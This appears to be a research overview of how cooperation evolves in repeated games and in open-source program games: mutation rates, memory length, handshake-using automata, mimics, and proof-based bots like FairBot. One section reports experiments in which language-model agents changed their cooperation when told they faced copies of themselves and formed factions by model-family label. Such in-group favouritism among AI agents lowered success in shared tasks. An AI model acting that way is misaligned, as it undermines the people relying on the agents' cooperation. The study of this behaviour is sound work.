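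Remembering one's own last move also helps cooperation. Among stochastic reactive strategies, weak selection most favoured a generous strategy only when c/b was below about 0.25. Among stochastic memory-one strategies, it most favoured a variant of win-stay, lose-shift for c/b up to about 0.45. Win-stay, lose-shift itself fails when c/b exceeds 0.5, because AllD alternately earns b and 0 against it, and the average, b/2, is then more than the b − c from mutual cooperation.

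Baek and colleagues also changed which mutants appeared while keeping the strategy set the same. They first drew each cooperation probability uniformly between 0 and 1, then made values near 0 and 1 much more likely and cut the mistake rate from 1% to 0.01%. With both changes, cooperation rose considerably when the cost of cooperating was intermediate.

### How frequent mutation protects reciprocators

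*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* uses a model with only AllD, GTFT and AllC to explain why mutation matters. The table gives the row player's payoff per round when b = 1, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1.

| | AllD | GTFT | AllC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AllC | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If AllD and GTFT are the only strategies and mutations are very rare, a large population spends nearly all its time at GTFT, provided q is below (1 − c)/(1 + c), or 0.18 here. If AllC is added, the population instead spends nearly all its time at AllD, whatever the values of c and q. AllC is a neutral mutant of GTFT, so it replaces GTFT with probability 1/N, and AllD then replaces AllC easily. GTFT is much less likely to replace AllD, because it earns less than AllD until it makes up about 26% of the population, and the chance that a single mutant's descendants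 reach that share shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

More frequent mutation restores cooperation without removing AllC. With 100 players, almost everyone defected when the mutation rate was below 0.4%. Between about 2.5% and 6%, most players used GTFT and the cooperation rate was about 90%. Mutation keeps adding GTFT players to a defecting population, so they are more likely to reach the 26% share they need. It also keeps adding defectors to a GTFT population, which breaks the tie between GTFT and AllC.

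Even a few defectors make it much harder for AllC to replace GTFT. Against a defector, a GTFT player loses 0.07 per round and an AllC player loses 0.70. If 2% of the population defects, GTFT players earn 0.0126 more per round than AllC players on average. At the study's selection strength, this reduces the chance that a single AllC player's descendants replace GTFT from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2 million, assuming the share of defectors stays at 2%.

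Defectors need not pass on their strategy for this effect to occur. In a variant of the model, players sometimes used a random strategy for a single interaction without adopting it. Cooperation again peaked when they did this at intermediate rates, although the effect was smaller. Boyd and Lorberbaum had shown that a suitable mix of mutants can undermine any pure strategy, cooperative or not, but random mutation in this model weakens AllD and strengthens GTFT.

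The effect also appears in larger strategy sets. Cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 1–3% for stochastic reactive strategies and 3–5% for stochastic memory-one strategies, and at these rates it was high even when c/b exceeded one half. Much higher rates brought cooperation close to zero, because AllD does best against a random mixture of strategies.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) found no such benefit in populations of 100. Cooperation was 82.5% without mutation and 75.6% at a mutation rate of 30%. With eight runs at each rate, the difference is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty. Populations that already cooperate this much also have little to gain.

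### The update rule, biased mutation and the noise floor

Each generation in Nowak's basic model has three steps.

1. Every individual picks a random partner and plays an endless repeated game with it. Others may pick the same individual, so each plays two games on average, and its payoffs are added together.
2. With probability μ, an individual adopts a new strategy drawn at random.
3. Otherwise it picks another individual as a role model and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_F)/2)). Here π_R is the role model's payoff, π_F is the individual's own and β is the strength of selection.

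At β = 10, an individual has a 50% chance of copying a role model that earned the same payoff and a 73% chance of copying one that earned 0.2 more. Luck affects these payoffs because each individual meets so few others, but allowing up to 100 partners each made almost no difference. Using a single partner saves so much computing time that Nowak could simulate populations of up to 100,000. The earlier mutation study had everyone play everyone else, in populations of at most 200.

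New strategies usually contain extreme probabilities. For each entry, the program chooses the lowest permitted value (0.0001) with probability 1/3, the highest (0.9999) with probability 1/3, and otherwise a value drawn uniformly from the range between them. Because no probability can reach 0 or 1, even a player who means to always cooperate will defect about once in 10,000 rounds. Every history therefore has some chance of occurring, and the opening moves do not affect long-run payoffs.

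The bias makes strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift far easier to find. With it, one memory-one mutant in 81 is win-stay, lose-shift, apart from the noise. If the program drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1, only about one mutant in 100 million would come within 0.01 of that strategy on all four probabilities. Without the bias, many games stayed below maximum payoff. The results therefore depend on the mutation scheme as well as on memory.

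### From 100 individuals to 1,000

Nowak tested 289 games. In each, players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets u and the defector gets 1 + v. Both u and v range from −8 to 8, and their signs determine the type of game.

| Game | u | v | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Negative | Positive | Defect |
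| Snowdrift | Positive | Positive | The opposite of the other player's move |
| Stag Hunt | Negative | Negative | The same as the other player's move |
| Harmony | Positive | Negative | Cooperate |

When u + v is below 1, two players earn the most by always cooperating. When it is above 1, they earn more by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Some of Nowak's prisoner's dilemmas have u + v above 1, so maximum payoff does not always mean full cooperation.

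| Strategies | 100 individuals, μ = 0.0001 | 1,000 individuals, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | Many prisoner's dilemmas stay at low payoffs | Maximum payoff in all games except most Snowdrift games |
| Memory-two | Similar, but better in Snowdrift games | Maximum payoff in all four types of game |

A population in the first column produces one mutant every 100 generations on average, and a population in the second produces ten per generation. Raising the mutation rate alone helped populations of 100 somewhat. In populations of 1,000, memory-two strategies reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games when Nowak averaged ten runs, although a few single runs fell short.

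In the prisoner's dilemma, the improvement came mainly from population size and mutation, since memory-one strategies were already sufficient with 1,000 individuals. Memory-two strategies also needed large populations. In a donation game with c/b of about 0.95, their median cooperation rate was 54% with 100 individuals, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

Longer memory mattered when strategies were deterministic apart from noise. Nowak ran the same process with only the deterministic memory-one strategies and then with only the deterministic memory-two strategies. The memory-one strategies reached maximum payoff only in some Stag Hunt and Harmony games, while the memory-two strategies reached it in every game. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* helps explain why the memory-one strategies failed. When mistakes are rare, only three of the 16 fully cooperate with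 their own copies. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift can be a Nash equilibrium, and in the donation game that requires b to be at least 2c. In most of the prisoner's dilemmas Nowak tested, the temptation to defect is stronger than this condition allows.

### The Hold-trap in Snowdrift games

In most Snowdrift games, two players do best if one cooperates while the other defects and they share the two roles equally. The memory-one strategies SWAP and HOLD can both achieve this. SWAP players exchange roles after every round. HOLD players keep their roles until a mistake ends the arrangement, so each player has each role for long periods. Both strategies choose at random after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which lets two players with the same strategy settle into different roles.

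SWAP is a Nash equilibrium in all the Snowdrift games where taking turns pays best, but HOLD almost never is. If the defector's role pays more than the cooperator's, a mutant in a HOLD population can gain by always defecting after a round in which both players made the same move, leaving the other player to take the worse role. Once everyone does this, each player cooperates only after a round in which they cooperated and the other player defected. Pairs then spend about half their time in mutual defection and earn only half the maximum. Baek and colleagues found that weak selection favours this same strategy at intermediate costs in the donation game. SWAP cannot invade a population that plays it, and Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap".

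Populations that start with random strategies tend towards HOLD because it gets a higher payoff than SWAP against random opponents. HOLD and its opponent make different moves in about 59% of these rounds, compared with 51% for SWAP, and in Snowdrift games such rounds give higher payoffs on average. When Nowak started populations with SWAP strategies instead, they kept the maximum payoff, so the memory-one set contained a good solution that evolution usually did not reach.

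Memory-two strategies avoid the trap because HOLD and SWAP both have versions that are efficient and stable. In these games, the extra memory improves coordination, but players who take turns still cooperate only half the time.

### Long stays in cooperation and eventual exit

García and van Veelen proved that a population can leave any equilibrium, but their theorem doesn't give the time this takes. Nowak measured how long cooperation lasted before it broke down in a donation game with memory-one strategies and c/b = 0.95. He counted a cooperative spell from when cooperation rose above 90% until it fell below 70%. With 1,000 individuals and β = 10, the average spell lasted up to about 50,000 generations. Spells typically ended because reciprocators drifted towards AllC and became too lenient.

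In populations of 1,000, a moderate mutation rate made cooperative spells about 2.5 times as long as they were when mutations were very rare. Nowak attributes this to mutation maintaining a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards AllC. In populations of 100, more mutation only shortened the spells, probably because small populations often contain no defectors for lenient players to lose to. At a mutation rate of 0.0003, where cooperation lasted longest in the larger populations, a population of 1,000 produces a mutant about every three generations, while a population of 100 produces one about every 33.

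Mutation also shortens periods of defection by supplying the reciprocators that end them. These periods lasted roughly 80,000 to 270,000 generations when mutations were very rare, depending on population size, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.005. A population that alternated between 50,000 generations of cooperation and 500 of defection would cooperate 99% of the time, even though every period of cooperation ended. With stronger selection (β = 100), populations of 1,000 cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04.

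Nowak's assumptions also differ from those behind the theorem and the simulations García and van Veelen ran to illustrate it.

| | García and van Veelen | Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Unlimited | One or two rounds |
| Mistakes | None | At least one in 10,000 decisions |
| Mutation rate in simulations | 0.0001 | 0.01 in the main results |
| Possible mutants | Any strategy in the theorem, small changes to automata in the simulations | Random draws from the whole set, biased towards extreme probabilities |

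Population size alone cannot explain why their simulations kept cycling, since the populations had up to 1,024 individuals. The mutation rate may explain part of it. In Nowak's donation game with β = 100, populations of 1,000 spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.0001. But the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of each assumption.

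The choice of mutants matters because the theorem allows a mutant tailored to the weakness that drift has created, whereas Nowak's mutants are random. A memory-two strategy has 16 entries, so a particular combination of extreme values appears about once in 43 million mutants. A run of a million generations with 1,000 individuals and μ = 0.01 produces only 10 million mutants. Many exploiters need the right values in only a few entries, so they will still appear, but one that needs an exact combination may not.

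Drawing whole strategies at random also makes reciprocity easier to reach. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen found less cooperation when a mutation could change only one part of a strategy. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a more extreme case, in which reciprocity never arose by itself in evolving populations of robots. But when the researchers added an average of one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and led to relatively high levels of helping.

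### Memory of three rounds and more

Memory-three strategies are too numerous to search systematically, so, as Nowak notes, researchers do not know how far longer memory promotes cooperation when b is only slightly larger than c. One proposed strategy sustains full cooperation at b/c = 1.2 by remembering five rounds. This matches a simple calculation in which a defector saves c once and then loses b − c in each of n rounds of punishment. Defection brings no net gain when n is at least c/(b − c), which is five at this ratio. But two rounds of memory were enough in Nowak's simulations of a donation game with b/c = 1.125.

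Glynatsi and colleagues made longer memories manageable by studying strategies that respond only to the opponent's last n moves. For n = 2, let p_CD be the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and then defected, and define the other probabilities in the same way. A strategy that never defects first sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium in the donation game exactly when

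(p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The first condition makes alternating between cooperation and defection unprofitable. Over two rounds, an alternating opponent loses c once and expects to receive b(p_CD + p_DC). Its net payoff, b(p_CD + p_DC) − c, must not exceed the 2(b − c) it would earn by cooperating. The second condition makes AllD unprofitable in the same way. At b = 2c, the strategy may forgive at most three quarters of single defections, averaged over the two possible orders, and at most half of double defections. These equilibria hold against opponents with any length of memory.

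Similar equilibria exist for every memory length n, even among strategies that only count how often the opponent cooperated in the last n rounds. In these equilibria, the maximum probability of cooperating falls by c/(nb) for each time the opponent defected in those rounds. But in the same study's simulations, which used n from one to three and mostly rare mutations, longer memory raised cooperation only when strategies could also respond to the order of the opponent's moves.

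Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, found that longer memory increases the number of ways to stabilize cooperation in games with few players. When memory length could also evolve, longer memories tended to spread in these games, and cooperation then evolved even when its benefits were low. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, measured how much a strategy contributes to cooperation across a population and likewise found that long-memory strategies promote cooperation more effectively than short-memory ones. Having more ways to stabilize cooperation does not by itself determine how soon a population finds one or how long it stays there.

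## Trained strategies that recognize their own kind

In the evolutionary models discussed so far, mutation produced new strategies blindly, and selection favored those that earned higher payoffs. Researchers can also train strategies by searching for those that best meet a chosen objective against a chosen set of opponents. Strategies trained to earn high payoffs in tournaments cooperated with most opponents. Of three strategies trained to take over populations, two cooperated almost exclusively with copies of themselves.

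### How tournament rankings depend on the field

In Axelrod's tournaments, every entry played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the highest average payoff won. TFT won the first tournament against a field of 14 and the second against a field of 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code from the second tournament running again. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some entries make random choices. TFT won 63% of the repetitions. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like TFT but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won most of the rest.

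The field suited TFT because entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Players cooperated in 75% of all moves. When the researchers added one to four of 209 other strategies, TFT still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments, but it dropped out of the top 16 when they added all 209. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that TFT's success also depends on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs.

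Researchers can avoid hand-picking a field by entering every strategy of a given kind. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with up to 6,000 strategies at once. Each strategy started with 100 copies, and its numbers in the next generation were proportional to its score. One field contained all 1,024 deterministic rules that use a player's own last move and the opponent's last two. The winner inspired a simple hybrid that plays TFT until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects forever. When added to the same 1,024 rules, the hybrid came first and TFT came 13th. AllD did well in some single tournaments but declined over the generations, once the strategies it exploited had died out. These competitions had no mutation, so extinct strategies could not reappear.

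Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained automata, lookup tables and small neural networks against more than 170 opponents. In each generation, they usually kept the 10 of 40 candidates with the highest average payoff and refilled the population with altered and recombined versions. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the first 11 places and TFT never won. The top strategy, a lookup table that uses the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, averaged 2.96 per round but outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. AllD outscored about 162 but did not make the top 15. The best strategies never defected first, although they exploited weak opponents when they could. They also had an advantage because they had trained against much of the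 field.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran more than 45,000 tournaments among random groups drawn from 195 strategies. Trained strategies still took most of the top places when matches had a fixed length and no errors, but no strategy did well under all conditions. Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament, retaliated, and forgave more when errors were possible. Many also took somewhat more than an equal share from weaker opponents, contrary to Axelrod's advice not to be envious. Zero-determinant strategies ranked low because they seek an advantage over every opponent and cannot switch to mutual cooperation against strong ones.

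### Training strategies to take over a population

As a strategy spreads through a population, it meets copies of itself more and more often, whereas in a tournament it rarely or never does. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied this difference in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* by running every pair of 164 strategies through a Moran process without mutation, in populations of 2 to 14 players. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and fitness was a player's total payoff, which makes selection strong.

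Three of the 164 strategies are finite automata that the researchers trained for this setting. Each training population started with half its members playing the candidate strategy and half playing one of 150 opponents. The objective was the candidate's average chance of taking over the population. Fewer than 50 generations of training produced the automata below.

- **TF1** opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect. If the opponent makes the same three moves, TF1 cooperates from then on but retaliates against any later defection. Only one other strategy, which opens with a fixed sequence of 20 moves, ever established cooperation with it.
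- **TF2** plays cooperate, defect, defect against its copies and then cooperates. It also cooperates with two strategies that have similar openings, and sometimes makes peace with a few forgiving ones such as generous tit-for-tat. It defects against nearly everyone else.
- **TF3** has no handshake. It can cooperate with any strategy but tolerates only a few defections before defecting for the rest of the match.

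TF1 and TF2 developed their handshakes through training. Both strategies resemble Collective Strategy (CS), which its designers wrote for evolutionary contests. CS cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. If its opponent does the same, CS cooperates until that opponent defects again. Against any other opponent, it defects on every later move.

A handshake needs at least one defection, because so many strategies start by cooperating that a purely cooperative opening would not distinguish a strategy's own kind from the rest. But each defection lowers a strategy's payoff, and some opponents punish a first-round defection especially harshly. A single defection in the second or third round therefore loses about as little payoff as a signal can.

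Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training objective, since automata trained for payoff did not develop them. The objective cannot be the whole explanation, because TF3 was trained for the same objective. TF3 also had 8 internal states instead of 16, trained in smaller populations and faced a 1% chance of error on each move, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Errors are a plausible explanation, because at that rate two CS players would cooperate for only about 50 rounds on average before a mistake permanently ended their cooperation. In their 2017 preprint, Knight and colleagues also warned that noise could make handshakes brittle.

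### The best invaders and the best resisters

In a population of 14, a neutral mutant takes over one time in 14, or 7.1%. The best invader was a 16-state automaton trained for tournament payoff, which took over 21.0% of the time on average. Its median was only 7.9%, close to the neutral rate, because many resident strategies never defect first. The invader cooperates with them, so chance determines whether it takes over. Its average is higher because it can exploit some of the other residents.

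The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, opening moves that let them recognize their own kind. The table gives results for populations of 14, in which residents repel a neutral mutant 92.9% of the time. The designed strategy called Handshake opens like CS, but once an opponent has matched the opening, it cooperates whatever the opponent does next.

| Strategy | Rank as invader | Rank as resister | Average chance of repelling a mutant | Against its worst opponent |
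|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 23 | 1 | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| TF1 | 46 | 2 | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| TF2 | 30 | 3 | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| Handshake | 49 | 6 | 98.1% | 51.4% |
| TF3 | 16 | 13 | 95.9% | 92.1% |

Handshakes work so well in defence because they make otherwise neutral mutants lose. Any strategy that never defects first is neutral in a population of TFT or grim trigger. In a population of CS players, the same strategy fails the opening handshake, and the CS players defect against it for the rest of the match. Grim trigger's median chance of repelling a mutant was 92.1%, again about the neutral figure, while CS's was almost 100%. The handshake is a disadvantage when invading, because a lone invader meets mostly other strategies and defects against them when it could have cooperated.

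Zero-determinant strategies did poorly in all but the smallest populations. One extortionate strategy ranked 16th as an invader with two players, 81st with three and 145th with 14. In larger populations, extortioners earn little from one another, which is the weakness Adami and Hintze identified. A generous zero-determinant strategy did better as populations grew, but with 14 players it still ranked only 70th as an invader and 68th as a resister.

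These middling ranks are consistent with Stewart and Plotkin's proof that generous strategies are robust. The proof concerns weak selection in an endless game, and it guarantees only that no single mutant does better than a neutral one. To rank high as a resister, a strategy must repel mutants more often than the neutral rate, which a robust strategy need not do.

### The secret handshake and the mimic

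A theory of such signals appeared in the biological literature long before anyone trained an automaton to use them. In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, Robson (1990) considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some of which give everyone a higher payoff than others. Suppose a population has settled on a worse one. A mutant sends a signal that does not reduce its payoff, then plays the better strategy against anyone who sends the same signal and the common strategy against everyone else. It does as well as the residents against residents and better against its own copies, so it can spread. Robson called the signal a "secret handshake".

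Cooperation is harder to sustain in the one-round prisoner's dilemma because defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Signallers can invade a population of defectors, since they earn 3 from one another and 1 from everybody else. But a mimic that sends the signal and defects earns 5 from each signaller. Once mimics take over, the signal no longer identifies cooperators and everyone earns 1 again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a version in which players send costly signals before each round. They showed that even as mutations become vanishingly rare, the population cooperates a positive fraction of the time.

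In the repeated game, the opening moves can serve as the signal. The next table compares AllD, the two designed strategies that cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, and a mimic that makes the same two moves and then always defects. Each entry is the row player's total points over 200 rounds without errors.

| | AllD | CS | Handshake | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 200 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
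| CS | 199 | 598 | 598 | 201 |
| Handshake | 199 | 598 | 598 | 4 |
| Mimic | 199 | 206 | 994 | 202 |

Against AllD, CS and Handshake lose only one point because of the opening. Two CS players score 598 each when they meet, so in a large population CS does better than AllD once it makes up more than about 0.25% of players. In a population of 14, a lone CS player scores slightly less than the AllD players, but two CS players score clearly more. With total payoff as fitness, the Moran process formula gives a single CS player a 21% chance of replacing AllD, three times that of a neutral mutant.

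The mimic's success depends on how its opponent responds to defection after the handshake. The mimic earns 994 against Handshake, which keeps cooperating while the mimic defects. A single mimic therefore has a 46% chance of taking over a population of 14 Handshake players. Against CS, the mimic gains from only one defection, because CS defects in every later round. It earns 206, far less than the 598 that CS players earn from each other, and its chance of taking over falls to about one in 9,000.

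Because CS keeps retaliating after the opening, its handshake does not need to be secret. CS uses the opening to choose which opponents to try cooperating with, then continues or stops depending on their later behaviour. This explains the largest difference among the resisters, which is between the worst results of CS and Handshake. At least one strategy in the library replaced Handshake almost half the time, while none did noticeably better than a neutral mutant against CS.

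### What an open-ended strategy set changes

For any handshake, however long, an open-ended strategy set contains another strategy that makes the same opening moves and then defects. A longer handshake may delay the arrival of such a mimic, because fewer random mutants will happen to match it, but cannot prevent it.

Retaliation stops the mimic but leaves another way out. CS players never defect against each other after the opening, so nothing in normal play tests whether they would still retaliate. Handshake earns exactly as much as CS in a population containing only the two, so it can spread by chance, as AllC can among TFT players. If h is the share of Handshake in a large population and the rest play CS, a rare mimic earns

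994h + 206(1 − h) = 206 + 788h.

This exceeds the residents' 598 when h is above about 50%. Mimics can then spread, but they may fail to take over if they eliminate Handshake first and CS remains.

Defection would not last either. In a population of mimics, CS gains an advantage once its share exceeds about 0.25%, because its first cooperative move after the opening distinguishes it from a mimic. AllD can also replace the mimics, because it skips their cooperative first move, and CS can then invade AllD. Handshakes therefore fit the pattern of indirect invasions that García and van Veelen found for strategies in general.

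The experiments with 164 strategies could not show such a cycle because they placed only two strategies in a population at a time and had no mutation, so no neutral mutant could help a third strategy invade. In the library, CS cooperated only with itself and Handshake, so it had only one neutral mutant. An open-ended set contains infinitely many, which all match the opening and then cooperate but respond differently to defection. The near-perfect resistance of CS is therefore partly a result of which strategies programmers had contributed to the library. A handshake also reveals only the moves an opponent has made so far, whereas comparing source code could reveal how it would respond to defection.

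### Cooperation with everyone and cooperation within a group

A population of CS players earns 2.99 per round and a population of TFT players earns 3, so average payoffs in uniform populations hardly distinguish them. When the two meet, both cooperate in the first round, CS defects in the second, and both defect for the rest of the match. CS earns 206 points and TFT earns 201, whereas two TFT players would have earned 600 each. In a large population with equal numbers of both, the average payoff is about 2.0 per round. It would be 3 if CS were replaced with any strategy that never defects first.

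Neither strategy can invade the other when rare. Which one spreads depends almost entirely on which is in the majority, because CS gains the advantage at a share of 49.8%. Selection can thus end in nearly full cooperation after a period in which two groups that each cooperate internally defect against each other. Among CS players, a newcomer that cooperates with everyone does no better than a defector. Knight and colleagues describe TF1 and TF2 as trained to cooperate "only with like individuals" and suggest a parallel with how human groups separate insiders from outsiders.

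### Whether language models favour their own kind

The trained automata had to infer from moves whether they were facing a copy, but in experiments with language models, researchers have mostly told the models. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and then split equally between the two players. Each point contributed therefore returned 0.8 to each player, which raised the pair's total but lowered the contributor's own.

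The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second statement was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows the range of changes in average contribution across the four models when each was told its opponent had its own name. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each move.

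| Instruction to both players | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the common good | 0.4 to 2.8 points less | 0.5 less to 0.4 more |
| Rules only | 0.1 to 0.5 points more | 0.4 less to 0.3 more |
| Pursue your own payoff | 2.0 to 3.3 points more | 0.6 less to 0.5 more |

In the first study, models told to be selfish gave more to a supposed copy of themselves, while models told to be cooperative gave less. Most of the effect disappeared with the new procedure, and in several cases it reversed. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) proposes treating a model's adjustment to opponents described as "like you" as behavioural evidence of self-awareness. These results complicate that proposal, because the adjustment may depend heavily on how the experimenter words and repeats the description.

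Larger groups showed a more consistent preference. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in games with a shared goal. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they had to agree repeatedly on whom to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. No agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

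The researchers recorded which agents' votes followed the messages they received and used this to divide each group into communities. They scored how well the communities matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Scores were 0.02 to 0.08 when agents saw no family labels and 0.24 to 0.76 when they saw true ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels, giving agents false information about themselves and others, the communities matched the false labels with scores of 0.18 to 0.69. Labelling agents with arbitrary colour names also produced factions. In the strictly cooperative tasks, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and groups needed 30% more rounds on average to decide.

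Scores were near zero without labels, which suggests that the agents sorted themselves by label rather than by recognizing their own family's writing style. Anyone could have assigned these labels, which makes them even easier to copy than the opening moves of CS. But no agent in these games had a reason to deceive another, so the games do not test whether language models would exploit a false label or learn to retaliate against a mimic.

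## Programs that read each other's source code

A handshake reveals only the moves a player has already made, so a mimic can copy it and defect later. In an open-source game, players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma only once, so they can't judge an opponent by its past moves or retaliate later. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, because anyone who replaces a cooperative program with a defecting one also changes the code that the opponent reads.

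### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz, who defined program equilibrium in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

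The same method supports many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games. A pair of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each gets at least the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1. Two programs could each toss a coin when they recognize each other and defect against everyone else, which yields 2.25 each. One program could also always cooperate while its partner cooperates a third of the time, for payoffs of 1 and 4.33. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this one gives no reason to expect cooperation.

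CliqueBot is also brittle. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a version written in C++ and another written in Python would defect against each other, as would two copies that differ only by a comment in the code. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

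FairBot responds to what the opponent will do rather than to how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which can describe programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

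Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is hard to see because each copy seems to wait for the other. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them got it wrong at first.

The proof relies on a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean "PA proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows.

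1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other will. This follows directly from the code, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove A and can prove B. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Combining these steps, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Both FairBots find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

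Löb's theorem has a short proof, though the theorem may look like circular reasoning. The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means "if PA proves Ψ, then φ". Suppose PA proves Ψ, written □Ψ. PA can then prove that it proves Ψ, and these two facts give a proof of φ. So □Ψ implies □φ. By the theorem's premise, □φ implies φ, so □Ψ implies φ too. This is what Ψ means, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ in PA, and φ follows.

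FairBots end up cooperating with each other because they look for proofs of cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two CUPODs prove that they will both defect, and so they do. Although CUPOD is more trusting, it therefore does worse with copies of itself than FairBot does.

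Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, so it doesn't need proof that the opponent will cooperate unconditionally. CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot. Two CIMCICs also cooperate with each other, even though each makes its cooperation conditional on the other's.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and will defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

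PrudentBot runs the DefectBot test in PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom, because PA alone is too weak. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot will cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that DefectBot will cooperate. A proof that FairBot's search fails would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

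Barasz and colleagues proved that a program that bases its decision only on what PA can prove about how the opponent will treat it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot. Both opponents then provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart. To treat them differently, it would need a test involving some third program.

The table gives the row program's payoff.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
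|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

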